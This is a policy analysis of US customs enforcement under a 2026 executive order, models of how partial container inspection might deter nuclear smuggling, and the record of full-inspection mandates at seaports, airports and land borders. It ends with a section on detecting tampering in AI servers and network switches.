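The newest changes add information about the companies behind each shipment. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14411, *Strengthening Customs Enforcement*, on June 3, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It requires importers to disclose more about themselves, including their owners, business affiliations and expected import volumes. DHS must also sort importers into risk tiers based on their compliance history, enforcement actions and audit results. Importers that lose "good standing" with CBP, for example because CBP finds they have illegally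 imported fentanyl, are barred from importing.

The table tracks the order's progress. Its sources are the text in the Federal Register, a timeline by the law firm Holland & Knight, and two guides for importers: Shapiro's *Executive Order 14411 and Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026) and Braumiller Group's *The Foreign IOR Rule* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 3, 2026 | Trump signs the order |
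| July 16, 2026 | CBP introduces an inactive status for importers that file no entry for 366 days |
| September 2, 2026 | CBP publishes its notice on supply-chain disclosures, with comments due by December 1 |
| September 18, 2026 | CBP starts to void the numbers of importers whose registration details are inaccurate or incomplete |
| November 6, 2026 | CBP publishes a rule on foreign importers (91 FR 69977) |
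| November 30, 2026 | Deadline for the risk tiers and the definition of "good standing" |
| January 5, 2027 | The rule on foreign importers takes effect |
| May 6, 2027 | Last date for customs brokers to comply with it |

The order is mainly about unpaid duties, fraud and illegal goods, and it never mentions nuclear weapons. Braumiller Group describes the problem behind the November rule as debt collection. In February 2026, foreign importers outside CTPAT owed $1.01 billion in unpaid bills. CBP's audits since 2020 had found $1.16 billion in lost revenue from foreign importers, and CBP recovered 3.1 percent of it.

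The documents issued under the order also show that CBP knew little about the companies it was judging. Between July 2021 and June 2026, only 3.17 percent of the importers registered as foreign had named an owner or officer, because that part of the form was optional. CBP identifies manufacturers with a code built from a name and address. It acknowledged in its September notice that the code doesn't always identify the right party, can be the same for several companies, and sometimes arrives too late to be useful. CBP is considering replacing the code. It is also considering requiring the export documents that a foreign seller gave its own government, so that officers could catch smugglers who gave the two customs services different accounts of a shipment.

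That would help most against people who falsify documents. The risk tiers could help too, but they rest on compliance history, so an adversary could still benefit from using a company with a clean record. Searches found no rule creating the tiers. If CBP creates them, it could test whether they reflect actual risk by examining a random sample of containers from every tier, including the safest.

The November rule relies more heavily on trusted traders. A foreign importer will have to be validated under CTPAT or file through a licensed customs broker that has been validated. Only Canadian companies can currently qualify as foreign importers under CTPAT, and only 643 of about 3,100 brokers are validated, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Customs Issues Interim Final Rule Updating Requirements for Importers of Record*. Most foreign importers will therefore have to use one of those 643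 brokers. CBP expects the brokers to check who their clients are, who owns them and whether they can pay what they owe. This should make it harder to import through a shell company, but a broker works from documents and usually doesn't see the container.

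## What models of deterrence say about partial inspection

A smuggler may not try to ship a bomb if he thinks the attempt is likely enough to fail, and a customs agency may be able to convince him of that without imaging every container. Researchers' estimates of how many containers it would need to inspect range from about a quarter to all of them, mostly because the researchers make different assumptions about the smuggler.

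### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a smuggler gains *G* if his container gets through and loses *L* if inspectors catch him. Inspectors examine a share *p* of containers, and he can't tell which ones they will pick. An examination finds what he has hidden with probability *q*, so his chance of capture is *pq*. His expected gain from trying is (1 − *pq*)*G* − *pqL*, which is negative when

*pq* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

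If *L* is three times *G*, the right-hand side is one quarter, so he gives up once his chance of capture exceeds 25 percent. With a test that works 80 percent of the time, inspectors have to examine just over 31 percent of containers (0.25 divided by 0.8). Examining the other 69 percent would not deter this smuggler any further.

CBP images about 5 percent of containers. If it chose them at random and the test worked 80 percent of the time, the chance of capture would be 4 percent, which would deter only someone whose loss if caught was more than 24 times his gain if he succeeded. But CBP doesn't choose at random, and a smuggler who can get access to a trusted shipper's container may face a chance of capture close to zero.

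A smuggler who doesn't mind capture has an *L* of zero, so his threshold is 100 percent, and a test that sometimes fails can't reach it. Even if inspectors examine everything, a test that works 80 percent of the time deters only smugglers whose loss is more than a quarter of their gain.

The formula also leaves out the harm to the country doing the inspecting. At the 25 percent threshold, anyone who tries anyway has a 75 percent chance of success. A customs service can accept those odds for untaxed cigarettes, because it will have other chances to catch the same people, but not for a bomb that might do $1 trillion of damage, because one smuggler it had misjudged would be enough to cause that damage.

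Finally, the smuggler acts on what he believes the inspection rate to be, which may be wrong. If inspectors examine 31 percent of containers but he thinks they examine 15 percent, he puts his chance of capture at 12 percent and goes ahead. Publishing the rate might correct his estimate, but it might also embolden someone who had been overestimating it.

### What past smugglers seem to have risked

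Thompson (2021), in *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies*, compared thresholds like these with real cases of people smuggling radioactive or nuclear material across borders. Most of the recent cases were in the Transcaucasus and around the Black Sea, where annual incomes are typically under $5,000. The smugglers hoped to make tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a courier typically faced two to four years in prison. Thompson counted prison as lost income and estimated that the possible gains were two to five times the losses. Under the simple formula, deterring these smugglers would require a 67 to 83 percent chance of capture. Thompson preferred prospect theory, a psychological model in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which gave a range of 40 to 70 percent.

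The cases are a weak test of these figures. Of the 56 incidents that Thompson could describe in enough detail to use, about 25 happened before 2004, when few borders had detectors. In about 20 of the later ones, the smugglers might have expected at least a 25 percent chance of capture. Thompson found other explanations for 11 of these, such as a bribed official or a crossing where routine checks had stopped. The other nine may have been deliberate gambles, but corruption or ignorance could also explain them. The records also leave out almost everyone who considered smuggling and decided against it, which is the group where deterrence would be visible.

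In Thompson's model, buying more scanners can raise the chance of capture only so far, because an officer still has to find the material after an alarm. There are no public data on how often officers succeed, and Thompson used 50 percent as a placeholder. If that figure is right, the chance of capture can't go above 50 percent even with a perfect scanner at every crossing, and some smugglers would still think the attempt worthwhile.

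But these smugglers wanted money. A group that intends to detonate a bomb has different gains and losses, and modellers have had to invent values for them.

### Retaliation as a substitute for inspection

*Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect* (Bier and Haphuriwat, 2011) starts from the hypothesis that a high enough chance of detection might deter attackers. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis, 2011) adds the threat of retaliation. It concludes that full inspection is probably necessary unless the United States can retaliate severely against the attacker, in which case partial inspection may be enough.

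*Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) reproduces the model and its inputs. The attacker values a successful attack at the damage it does, which is $3 trillion in the best estimate. Acquiring and smuggling the weapon costs him $500 million to $1 billion. Retaliation costs him $2.98 trillion if the attack succeeds, and if inspectors foil it, either nothing or $50 billion.

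For a single weapon, the model reduces to the simple threshold. *G* is the damage minus the cost of retaliation and the cost of the weapon, which comes to $19 billion for a $1 billion weapon. *L* is the cost of the weapon plus any retaliation for a foiled attempt, so it is $1 billion if the United States ignores foiled attempts and $51 billion if it punishes them. The attacker's threshold is therefore 95 percent in the first case and 27 percent in the second.

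The table uses the same formula, with damage of $3 trillion and a $1 billion weapon. Its first two rows use the published inputs, and the others change the cost of retaliation.

| Cost of retaliation after a successful attack | Cost of retaliation after a foiled attempt | Chance of capture needed | Share to inspect with an 80 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.98 trillion | $50 billion | 27% | 34% |
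| $2.98 trillion | None | 95% | Full inspection falls short |
| $2.90 trillion | $50 billion | 66% | 83% |
| $3.00 trillion | $50 billion | None | None |
| None | $50 billion | 98% | Full inspection falls short |

Lowering one input from $2.98 trillion to $2.90 trillion, a change of less than 3 percent, raises the share to inspect from 34 to 83 percent. Raising it from $2.98 trillion by less than 1 percent removes the need to inspect anything. The result is this sensitive because the attacker's gain is the small difference between two very large guesses, each with a published range of $500 billion to $10 trillion. Haphuriwat and colleagues describe their findings as robust to assumptions about specific parameters. That is believable for the general conclusion that stronger retaliation reduces the need for inspection, but the model is too sensitive to its inputs to be used to choose a percentage.

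If the attacker sends two weapons in separate containers and needs only one to arrive, the required chance of catching each rises from 27 to 51 percent, assuming the second weapon costs as much as the first.

Shan and Zhuang add a step in which the United States decides, after the attempt, whether to retaliate. It carries out its threat only if retaliating costs less than the reputation it would lose by backing down plus the credit the public would give it for acting. An attacker who expects it to back down ignores the threat. The last row of the table covers an attacker who expects no retaliation even for a successful attack.

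### Whether threats can reach a nuclear smuggler

These models all assume an attacker who weighs consequences, and scholars disagree about whether a nuclear terrorist would. Shan and Zhuang review both sides. For the sceptics, they cite Allison's point that the Cold War superpowers couldn't hide their cities and industries from a counterattack, whereas a group like al-Qaeda doesn't have that worry. For the other side, they cite the 9/11 Commission's finding that terrorists study defences and plan around them, and Colin Gray's view that "the fact and expectation of strategic failure" can deter al-Qaeda. Even if a suicide bomber is willing to die, the bomber's leaders may not be willing to risk a weapon on a plan that probably won't work.

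Another proposal is to threaten whoever supplied the weapon. A government has territory to lose, and investigators might be able to trace nuclear debris to its source. The American Security Project, a think tank, expects the risk of identification to dissuade some suppliers but not others, and notes that American expertise in nuclear forensics has declined since the Cold War. The threat is also weaker if the group stole the material, because it might encourage governments to guard their stocks better but gives the thieves little reason to stop.

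Shan and Zhuang accept that retaliation won't deter some groups, either because they disregard it or because they want to look undeterrable so that governments stop trying to deter them. Inspection is more likely to deter these groups. A group that has spent years getting one bomb would lose a great deal if customs officers seized it, even if its members don't care what happens to them afterwards. The $500 million to $1 billion in Haphuriwat and colleagues' model may greatly understate that loss, because the group might be unable to buy another weapon at any price. But a group that values its bomb this much will also look for another way to deliver it.

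### What a limited budget could detect

Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, modelled the inspection system in much more detail. The government moves first, choosing which containers to test, how strictly, and whether to test abroad or at home, within a fixed budget and without holding up the ports. The smuggler then chooses how much shielding to use, a 20-foot or 40-foot container, and a certified or uncertified shipper. The government looks for the plan that gives the best chance of detection, assuming the smuggler will respond in the way most likely to avoid it.

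In the researchers' model, if inspectors test only the containers that CBP's targeting software marks as suspicious, the chance of catching a bomb from an uncertified shipper is never more than about 10 percent, whatever the budget. This limit follows from their assumptions that there is a 5 percent chance someone notices a broken seal and a 5 percent chance the software flags the container. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent.

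The researchers acknowledge choosing these values "somewhat arbitrarily", though they believed they had erred on the high side. At the time, the software flagged 2 to 3 percent of all containers, so they were assuming it was only about twice as good as chance at finding a bomb. If it flagged half of all bombs, the ceiling would be 52.5 percent, and the case against targeting would be much weaker. No audit of targeting has produced a figure that could replace their guess.

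The findings on shielding depend more on physics. In the model, the smuggler always uses as much lithium hydride shielding as he can, up to 13,000 pounds, and the radiation portals detect nothing. He also picks a 20-foot container full of steel, which gamma-ray imagers can't see through. The only way to catch him is to open containers that are too dense to image, including those from trusted shippers. Wein and colleagues estimated that a 90 percent chance of detection would cost about $2 billion a year at US ports or $11 billion a year abroad. CBO's later estimate for scanning abroad works out to $2.2–3.2 billion a year. Searches probably explain part of the gap, since Wein and colleagues budgeted for five-person teams to open containers.

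Detection costs much less if the smuggler is less capable. For a plutonium weapon behind less than about 25 centimetres of shielding, radiation checks of up to ten minutes at foreign port gates would give an 80 percent chance of detection for $640 million a year. With thicker shielding, achieving the same chance would cost about $9 billion. Wein and colleagues didn't know how much shielding terrorists could obtain, and they urged the government to stage mock attacks to find weaknesses.

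In one such test, ABC News had already shipped 15 pounds of depleted uranium in a lead-lined steel pipe. The person reading the scan missed it, although the object was clear on a later look. The model rules out such misses by assuming that the operator always notices shielding the imager can pick up.

Wein and colleagues thought that a 20 to 40 percent chance of detection might be enough to deter an attack, so they recommended randomly inspecting that share of trusted containers. They didn't derive this range. By the simple formula, it fits an attacker whose loss is 1.5 to 4 times his gain. In Haphuriwat and colleagues' model without retaliation for foiled attempts, the loss is one nineteenth of the gain. The recommendation therefore depends on a guess about the attacker's motives that other modellers didn't share. It also assumes that an inspection nearly always finds the bomb, so inspectors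 would have to open any container they couldn't see into.

The case for random checks on trusted shippers is stronger than the case for inspecting any particular percentage of containers, because without those checks a smuggler could choose a container that is nearly exempt from inspection.

### Moving the smuggler to another route

Smugglers don't have to use containers. CBO lists trucks and trains from Mexico and Canada, tunnels, other commercial ships, private yachts and aircraft as alternatives, and warns that these could become more attractive if the United States scanned many more containers. RAND's *Revisiting 100% Inspection* (2012) uses game theory to argue that other routes and the limits of detectors "severely constrain" how much full scanning could influence a determined attacker's decision. The Heritage Foundation's *One Hundred Percent Cargo Scanning and Cargo Seals* similarly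 objects that spending on scanning would distract from watching the trucks, trains and barges that use the landward side of American ports.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a group with one bomb is determined to use it. The bomb has a 90 percent chance of getting through in a container and a 70 percent chance on a fishing boat, so the group chooses the container. If inspectors raise the chance of detecting a bomb in a container from 10 percent to just over 30 percent, the group switches to the boat, and its chance of success falls from 90 to 70 percent. Raising container detection further, to 90 percent, doesn't lower this group's chance of success any more, because it is already using the boat.

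But 20 points is still a gain. If the group had picked the best route it could find, it wouldn't expect better chances on another, and a less familiar route may require more people and time and give someone more opportunities to talk. Wein and colleagues apply the same reasoning within the container system. They suggest testing all the dense and uncertified containers and some of the others if the government can't afford to test everything. This would push the smuggler towards containers where an imager works better.

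The gain depends on how much worse the next route is for the attacker, which isn't obvious. A light plane couldn't carry 13,000 pounds of shielding, but a boat that lands on an empty beach doesn't pass a radiation portal, so its crew may not need any. A container that crosses a land border does pass one, according to CBO. The new route could also lead to a more damaging target, for example if a group that would have lost its bomb at a port flies it over a city instead.

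Wein and colleagues did not estimate the chance of detection on the other routes, though they wanted someone to do so. Without that estimate, nobody can tell at what point further container inspection stops helping. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) sensibly calls for stronger efforts against smuggling both within legitimate trade and on routes outside it, but that doesn't settle how to divide the money between the two.

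### When full inspection pays for itself

Haphuriwat and colleagues' model assumes an attacker who will strike unless something deters him. It doesn't include the probability that such an attacker exists, so almost any spending looks worthwhile. By Shan and Zhuang's equations, if even full inspection wouldn't deter the attacker and the test works half the time, the government should still inspect every container as long as each inspection costs less than $125,000.

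In *Evaluating the Viability of 100 Per Cent Container Inspection at America's Ports*, Martonosi, Ortiz and Willis (2005) calculated how likely an attack would have to be for full scanning to justify its cost. They concluded that full scanning was cost-effective only if the likelihood of an attack or the damage from one was "quite high", and that even then land and labour costs could make it infeasible unless scanners improved a great deal.

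CBO's later cost estimates illustrate the method. Scanning at all 453 foreign ports would cost about $2.1–3.1 billion a year more than current practice. Suppose it would stop 70 more of every 100 attempts, and an attack would cost $1 trillion. Scanning would then prevent an average of $700 billion in damage per attempt. Dividing the extra annual cost by that amount gives the break-even probability, so scanning pays for itself if the chance of an attempt is at least 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year, or about one attempt every 230 to 340 years.

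Displacement makes the test harder to pass. If most smugglers would switch routes, so that scanning stopped only 20 more of every 100 attempts, full scanning would pass only if there were an attempt at least every 65 to 97 years. Someone who expects roughly one attempt a century would therefore narrowly oppose full scanning, but would support it if they ignored displacement.

These calculations leave out the cost of delay. Merrick and McLay, in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, describe earlier studies of better radiation sensors in which delays from frequent false alarms cost more than the reduction in attacks was worth. A port can measure that cost. But the break-even result depends heavily on the likelihood of an attack and on how a smuggler would respond to scanning, and nobody can measure either.

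## Where inspecting everything succeeded and where it stalled

Anyone can count the containers or vehicles an agency has tested, but the number of smugglers that full scanning would deter is guesswork. Besides containers at foreign ports, Congress has wanted full inspection of other traffic, through radiation checks at American seaports, checks on all cargo carried by passenger aircraft, and images of every vehicle at the land borders. The container mandate may have failed because it depended on foreign governments. The other cases offer a rough test of that explanation, because the United States controls the place of inspection in most of them.

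### Radiation portals at American seaports

The SAFE Port Act of 2006, which ordered the pilot abroad, also required the government to scan every container entering through the 22 busiest US seaports for radiation by December 31, 2007 (6 U.S.C. § 921). CBP testified in September 2008 that the country had no radiation portals at its borders before September 11, 2001. The agency had its first one running in Detroit by October 2002, and by the time of the testimony it was scanning 98 percent of arriving sea containers. CBP (2009) gave about the same figure the following April, when it had 409 portals at seaports.

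The figure may be slightly too high. FreightWaves' *CBP launches air cargo radiation detection program* gives 98 percent as the share of container shipments that arrive at the 22 largest ports, so CBP may have counted all the traffic at those ports rather than the containers it recorded going through a portal. DHS OIG's *United States Customs and Border Protection's Radiation Portal Monitors at Seaports* (2013) accepted that the 444 portals then in place met the 22-port requirement. But it also called for reports on how much each seaport used its portals, which suggests that nobody was routinely collecting this information.

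Still, CBP came close to testing everything within about six years. Most of the portals stand in lanes that nearly all containers must use to leave a port, GAO explained in 2012. Transshipment, which defeated the fixed scanners abroad, isn't a problem at these gates, because an imported container eventually has to come ashore and leave. A portal emits no radiation of its own, so the driver can stay in the cab and the port needs no safety zone. The result is either an alarm or no alarm, and officers can ignore every container that doesn't set one off. Congress also left out the smallest ports, where each scan would have cost the most, while the mandate for foreign ports had no such cut-off.

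However, shielding can defeat the test that CBP applied to nearly every container. CBP images only about 5 percent of these containers, even though they leave through the same gates.

### Why the better portal failed

DHS tried to replace many of these portals with a model that could also identify what it detected, so that fewer harmless trucks would need a second check. Its Domestic Nuclear Detection Office began working with CBP on the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal (ASP) in 2005 and expected the full program to cost $2 billion to $3 billion. Congress, worried about cost and performance, barred full-scale purchases until the Secretary certified a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". One of DHS's criteria for certification required the ASP to refer at least 80 percent fewer trucks carrying only natural radioactive material for further checks than the existing portals did.

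GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) describes CBP's tests of the advanced spectroscopic portal (ASP) at two land crossings and two seaports. In early 2009 the ASP referred more trucks for further inspection than the old portals did, and CBP stopped the test after about two weeks. Engineers then raised the alarm thresholds. In a second test that summer, the ASP referred about 70 percent fewer trucks, but most of its remaining alarms falsely indicated material for a nuclear weapon. Officers had to inspect each of those trucks thoroughly, and GAO warned that repeated false alarms could make them doubt a real one. At one point the ASP shut down without alerting anyone, and officers would have let unscreened cargo into the country if the old portals hadn't been running alongside it.

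DHS then decided to use the ASP only for second checks, which would have cost about $350 million. In its last test, in late 2010, the ASP failed 6 of 10 criteria. It sometimes wouldn't start in the morning or run for a full day, and direct sunlight interfered with it. It also raised so many false alarms for nuclear material masked by natural radiation that traffic backed up and CBP had to suspend testing.

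Sources date the cancellation differently because DHS ended the program in stages. The detection office's director told a House subcommittee in July 2011 that the ASP would not go ahead as planned. In October, Napolitano told Congress that she had decided to cancel it, and a DHS memorandum of July 2012 settled a dispute inside the department over whether she had actually cancelled it. GAO put the spending at more than $200 million, and Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011) put it at roughly $230 million.

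The failed tests were reason enough to cancel the ASP, but another reason officials gave was poorly supported. They said trucks had to pass through the ASP at an average of 2 miles per hour during secondary inspections, and that CBP couldn't control their speed that closely. When GAO asked for the data behind this, the detection office had none. Its acting director had also testified that truck weigh stations could keep trucks to the same speed.

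Engineers later got much of the hoped-for benefit from the old machines. Starting in April 2014, CBP introduced new settings that a national laboratory had developed for the existing portals. MarineLink reports that alarms fell by an average of 78 percent at seaports and 44 percent at land crossings. The seaport figure is close to the 80 percent reduction that the ASP had failed to achieve, though the two measures aren't identical. Fewer alarms are also an improvement only if the portals still catch the same threats.

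The same office also tried to build an automated imager to detect heavily shielded nuclear material. DHS spent $113 million on it, and GAO found that the office had planned to buy and deploy the machines without fully understanding that they wouldn't fit in CBP's inspection lanes. The office had hardly discussed operating requirements with CBP during the first year or more of the project.

### Air cargo and the certified shippers

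The 2007 act that mandated container scanning also required DHS to establish a system for checking cargo on passenger aircraft. The system had to cover half of the cargo by February 2009 and all of it by August 2010, including cargo on flights from abroad. Congress called this "screening", a term that refers to a review of documents in the port laws. For air cargo, GAO explains, it means a physical examination or a nonintrusive method of assessing whether the cargo poses a threat, which is closer to scanning or searching. It also allows more choice of method than section 982, which requires two specific tests.

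The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency responsible for air cargo, decided not to do all of this screening at airports. Its Certified Cargo Screening Program let approved manufacturers, shipping companies and freight forwarders check cargo before it reached the airport, according to OODA Loop's *Challenges Remain for TSA Passenger Cargo Screening Program* (2008). This spreads the work over many sites and can make each check easier, because manufacturers can examine goods as they pack them, while airport staff might have to take apart a loaded pallet shortly before a flight.

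CBP hadn't trusted terminal operators abroad with similar work, but TSA accepted the risk and relied on its own inspectors to supervise the certified companies. In 2008 GAO listed the supply of inspectors among the program's challenges, and in 2010 it was still asking TSA to set milestones for a study of how many staff it needed. Searches found no figure for the share of cargo that the certified companies checked, so it isn't possible to say how much they contributed to the result.

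TSA required airlines to have 75 percent of cargo screened from May 1, 2010. GAO doubted that domestic cargo could reach 100 percent by August without slowing trade, but DHS said at the deadline that it had met its domestic goal, according to *Air Cargo Screening Mandate Begins* (2010). The following March, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2011) still reported challenges in meeting the mandate.

TSA knew in advance that it would miss the deadline for inbound cargo, partly because it had limited power to regulate foreign entities. Searches for this report didn't establish when, or whether, inbound cargo reached 100 percent. The contrast with domestic cargo is good evidence that authority matters, because both came under the same law, agency and deadline.

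But Congress can impose some requirements abroad without much trouble. Under another part of the 2007 act, every container bound for the United States has had to carry a high-security seal since October 15, 2008. Six months after that date, CBP testified that its officers were seeing very high compliance. The seal rule required far less of foreign governments and ports than the scanning rule did, because shippers fit the seals themselves at little cost and an American officer can check one at a glance when the container arrives.

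### Cars, trucks and trains at the land border

If foreign consent had been the main obstacle, full imaging should have gone well at the land borders, where every vehicle already stops for a CBP officer. The Securing America's Ports Act of 2021 required only a plan for imaging all cars, trucks and rail containers there, with a goal of doing so by 2027, though news reports and even officials often call it a requirement to scan everything. CBO's *H.R. 5273, Securing America's Ports Act* (2020) made the same point about the House's version of the bill, so its cost estimate of about $300,000 covered the plan but no scanners. CBO expected full imaging near the end of the decade at the southern border and after 2030 at the northern one.

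CBP had mostly used its large imagers for vehicles that an officer had already selected for a second inspection. In 2020 it began installing drive-through machines in the lanes before the inspection booth. The driver stays in the vehicle while officers at a command centre check the image and tell the officer at the booth about anything odd. In a statement to Congress for CBP, Sabatino (2026) described this as a way to image more vehicles without interrupting traffic.

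The shares in the table come from GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) and, for January 2026, from FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away*. The earlier shares are for the southwest border, but FedScoop doesn't specify which border the January 2026 shares cover.

| Date | Cars imaged | Trucks imaged |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2020 | 2% | 16% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 8% | 27% |
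| February 2025 | 9% | 32% |
| January 2026 | 13% | 37% |
| CBP's projection with the systems it has bought | 40% | 70% |

At the pace of the last year in the table, CBP would scan 100 percent of trucks in a little under 12 years and 100 percent of cars in about 20. CBP expects to go faster. Sabatino told Congress in January that 38 more systems, due by the end of September 2026, would allow it to image 40 percent of cars and up to 70 percent of trucks. Searches found no later rates that would show whether the pace has increased. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to CBP in June 2026 to complain about slow deployment, and she was still citing equipment figures from February 2025.

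By those figures, 52 of the 153 systems that CBP planned to install were fully operational. CBP estimated that it would need 434 to image everything, at a cost of nearly $2 billion, so it had yet to buy 281. It was also struggling to use the machines it had. According to Latin Times, DHS's inspector general found in June 2025 that CBP had installed 50 of the 150 systems it had bought since 2020. Another 43, worth more than $96 million, were in storage, and five were unaccounted for.

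GAO's explanation is mostly about construction. The estimated price of a drive-through truck imager barely rose, from $4.0 million to $4.3 million, but the estimated cost of installing one rose from $1.3 million to between $4.2 million and $9.7 million. Some sites needed new buildings or power lines. Heat, sand and wind made new machines fail their acceptance tests, and imagers can interfere with the radiation portals in the same lanes. CBP also left nine southwest crossings out of its plan, including San Ysidro in California, the busiest in the country. The nine handle 38 percent of the car traffic at that border, and CBP hadn't worked out where to put the machines at the three largest. It has since promised to equip all nine by the end of fiscal year 2028.

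Installed machines sometimes went unused too. Officials at all four field offices that GAO visited said they didn't always have enough staff to use them fully, and at one crossing some truck imagers were switched off when the auditors came. In fiscal year 2024 only 51 percent of CBP's large imagers met its target of being available 95 percent of the time. Drivers can also choose a lane without an imager, as they could at Hong Kong and Busan, though local officials may then inspect them another way.

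Results from the new lanes suggest that scanning also burdens officers with many second inspections that lead to no seizure. In fiscal year 2024, officers who reviewed the images sent nearly 28,000 cars and more than 15,000 trucks for a second inspection. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the machines contributed to 82 seizures. The two periods only partly overlap, but the figures imply roughly 500 referrals for every seizure. Some of those seizures were large, and one supports imaging even trusted travellers' vehicles. At Calexico, California, an officer noticed something odd in a car in a trusted-traveller lane, and a search found about 200 pounds of methamphetamine.

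### Comparing the cases

By April 2009, six and a half years after the first portal was installed, CBP was checking all trucks and 95 percent of cars at the southern border for radiation. After nearly six years of installing imagers in the same kind of lane, it images about a third of trucks and an eighth of cars. The United States controls the land crossings in both cases, so a lack of authority over the lanes doesn't explain why imaging has lagged.

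CBP images 99 percent of inbound rail cargo, so imaging is not always slow to spread. A train moves slowly along one track through a fixed machine, and an officer reviews the pictures and can have the train stopped. Rail also produces far fewer pictures to review than trucks or cars would. If each picture took one minute, reviewing the 3.6 million rail containers that entered in fiscal year 2024 would require about 33 full-time officers, each working 1,800 hours a year. The 13 million trucks would require about 120 officers, and the 98.4 million cars more than 900.

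| Traffic | Legal duty | Test | Who controls the choke point | Date promised | Coverage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers at US seaports | Scan all at the 22 busiest ports | Radiation portal | CBP | December 2007 | About 98% of all arrivals by 2008 |
| Domestic air cargo | Check all on passenger aircraft | Physical or nonintrusive | TSA, airlines and certified shippers | August 2010 | 100%, by DHS's account |
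| Inbound air cargo | Same | Same | Foreign airports and airlines, with limited TSA power | August 2010 | Missed the deadline; later figure not found |
| Rail containers at land borders | Plan to image all | Imaging | CBP | 2027 | 99% |
| Trucks at land borders | Plan to image all | Imaging | CBP | 2027 | 37% |
| Cars at land borders | Plan to image all | Imaging | CBP | 2027 | 13% |
| Containers at foreign ports | Scan all before loading | Imaging and radiation portal | Foreign governments and terminal operators | July 2012 | Never enforced; 54–86% at three small pilot ports, 5% or less at two large ones |

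Control of the choke point seems to help a great deal but not to be enough. In every row with nearly complete coverage, American authorities could hold the traffic until someone had tested it. They could also hold cars and trucks, but those rows lack nearly complete coverage.

Finding space, finishing construction and having enough people to review the images have been harder problems than the cost of equipment. CBP's $2 billion estimate for land-border imagers, spread over ten years of traffic at the 2024 level, comes to less than $2 per scan. Even if construction tripled that, the cost would be only about $5 per scan. A radiation portal avoids most of the staffing problem because officers deal only with the alarms, though the ASP's false alarms would have brought some of that work back.

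Definitions also affect which programs count as successes. The seaport duty covers 22 ports, and the air cargo rule accepts several kinds of test. At the land border, CBP could satisfy the 2021 act by writing a plan. Since 2015, CBP has had a goal of inspecting 100 percent of "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers, but GAO found that its officials couldn't say how to define "high-risk", so nobody can tell whether CBP is meeting the goal.

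Seven rows are too few to show what caused these results. CBP runs most of the programs, and they started at different times with different budgets. Several likely causes also occur together, since the passive test needs the fewest people and the least space. The evidence still casts doubt on the idea that foreign consent was the only thing missing. If every foreign government had agreed to the container mandate in 2007, large ports would still have had to find room for the imagers, and someone would have had to read more than ten million images a year.

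## What is known about inspecting AI servers and switches

A data-centre operator can hold every server at its own loading dock, so it avoids much of what stopped container scanning abroad. It still needs a test that finds tampering, and most of the public evidence about such tests comes from prototypes and laboratories.

### Documented and disputed tampering

The best-documented cases of tampering involve network equipment. Der Spiegel in December 2013 and Glenn Greenwald's 2014 book *No Place to Hide* drew on documents that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents describe how the agency intercepted equipment on its way to chosen customers, altered it and sent it on. Because they are the agency's own, they are strong evidence that this happened, but they don't show how often. The attacker they describe alters one customer's delivery and leaves other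 units of the same model alone, so an inspector with a clean unit for comparison might notice the change.

The best-known claim about servers is much weaker. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to circuit boards made for the server company Super Micro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied it, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials. A firm that Super Micro hired to test its boards found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. This counts against the story, because an owner could photograph an extra chip and show it to others. The story still influenced research. *FPIC* (2022), a set of circuit-board images for developing automatic inspection, lists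 it first among its references.

Altered hardware can also reach a buyer through counterfeits. *Parasitic Circus* (2024), a paper on checking circuit boards, cites a 2020 report in which the security company F-Secure examined fake Cisco switches. F-Secure found that the fakes got around Cisco's authenticity checks but found no backdoor, so the makers probably wanted profit. The switches' owner noticed a problem only when they stopped working after a software update.

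US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, according to Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation. Two people in the supply chain said that in one 2024 case, there were trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the Dell servers themselves. Another person had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. Dell said it wasn't aware of any such government program. If the sources are right, someone opened AI servers between the factory and the customer, and people in the supply chain couldn't tell Reuters who had done it or where. None of these reports describes a hostile implant in an AI server.

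### Tests from cheapest to dearest

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Practical on every unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and shipping records | Missing or swapped units | Any change inside the right unit | Yes |
| Seals and weight | An opened case or a heavy added part | Tampering before sealing; very small parts | Yes |
| Attestation and firmware comparison | Altered firmware; swapped parts that identify themselves | Parts that don't identify themselves | Yes, on models that support it |
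| Power measurement | Unusual behaviour during a set task | Changes that the task doesn't activate | Unproven outside the laboratory |
| Visual or X-ray comparison with a reference unit | Added, missing or moved parts | Changes inside a chip; changes the reference unit shares | Photographs probably, detailed X-rays no |
| Teardown | Changes inside a chip | Changes in the units left intact | No, because it destroys the unit |

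**Serial numbers and weight.** Staff can check serial numbers with a barcode reader as they unpack servers. Weighing is also quick, but an AI server can weigh more than 100 kilograms, so a one-gram part would change the total by less than 0.001%, a change that ordinary differences in cables and screws could easily hide. There are no public error rates for either check on servers.

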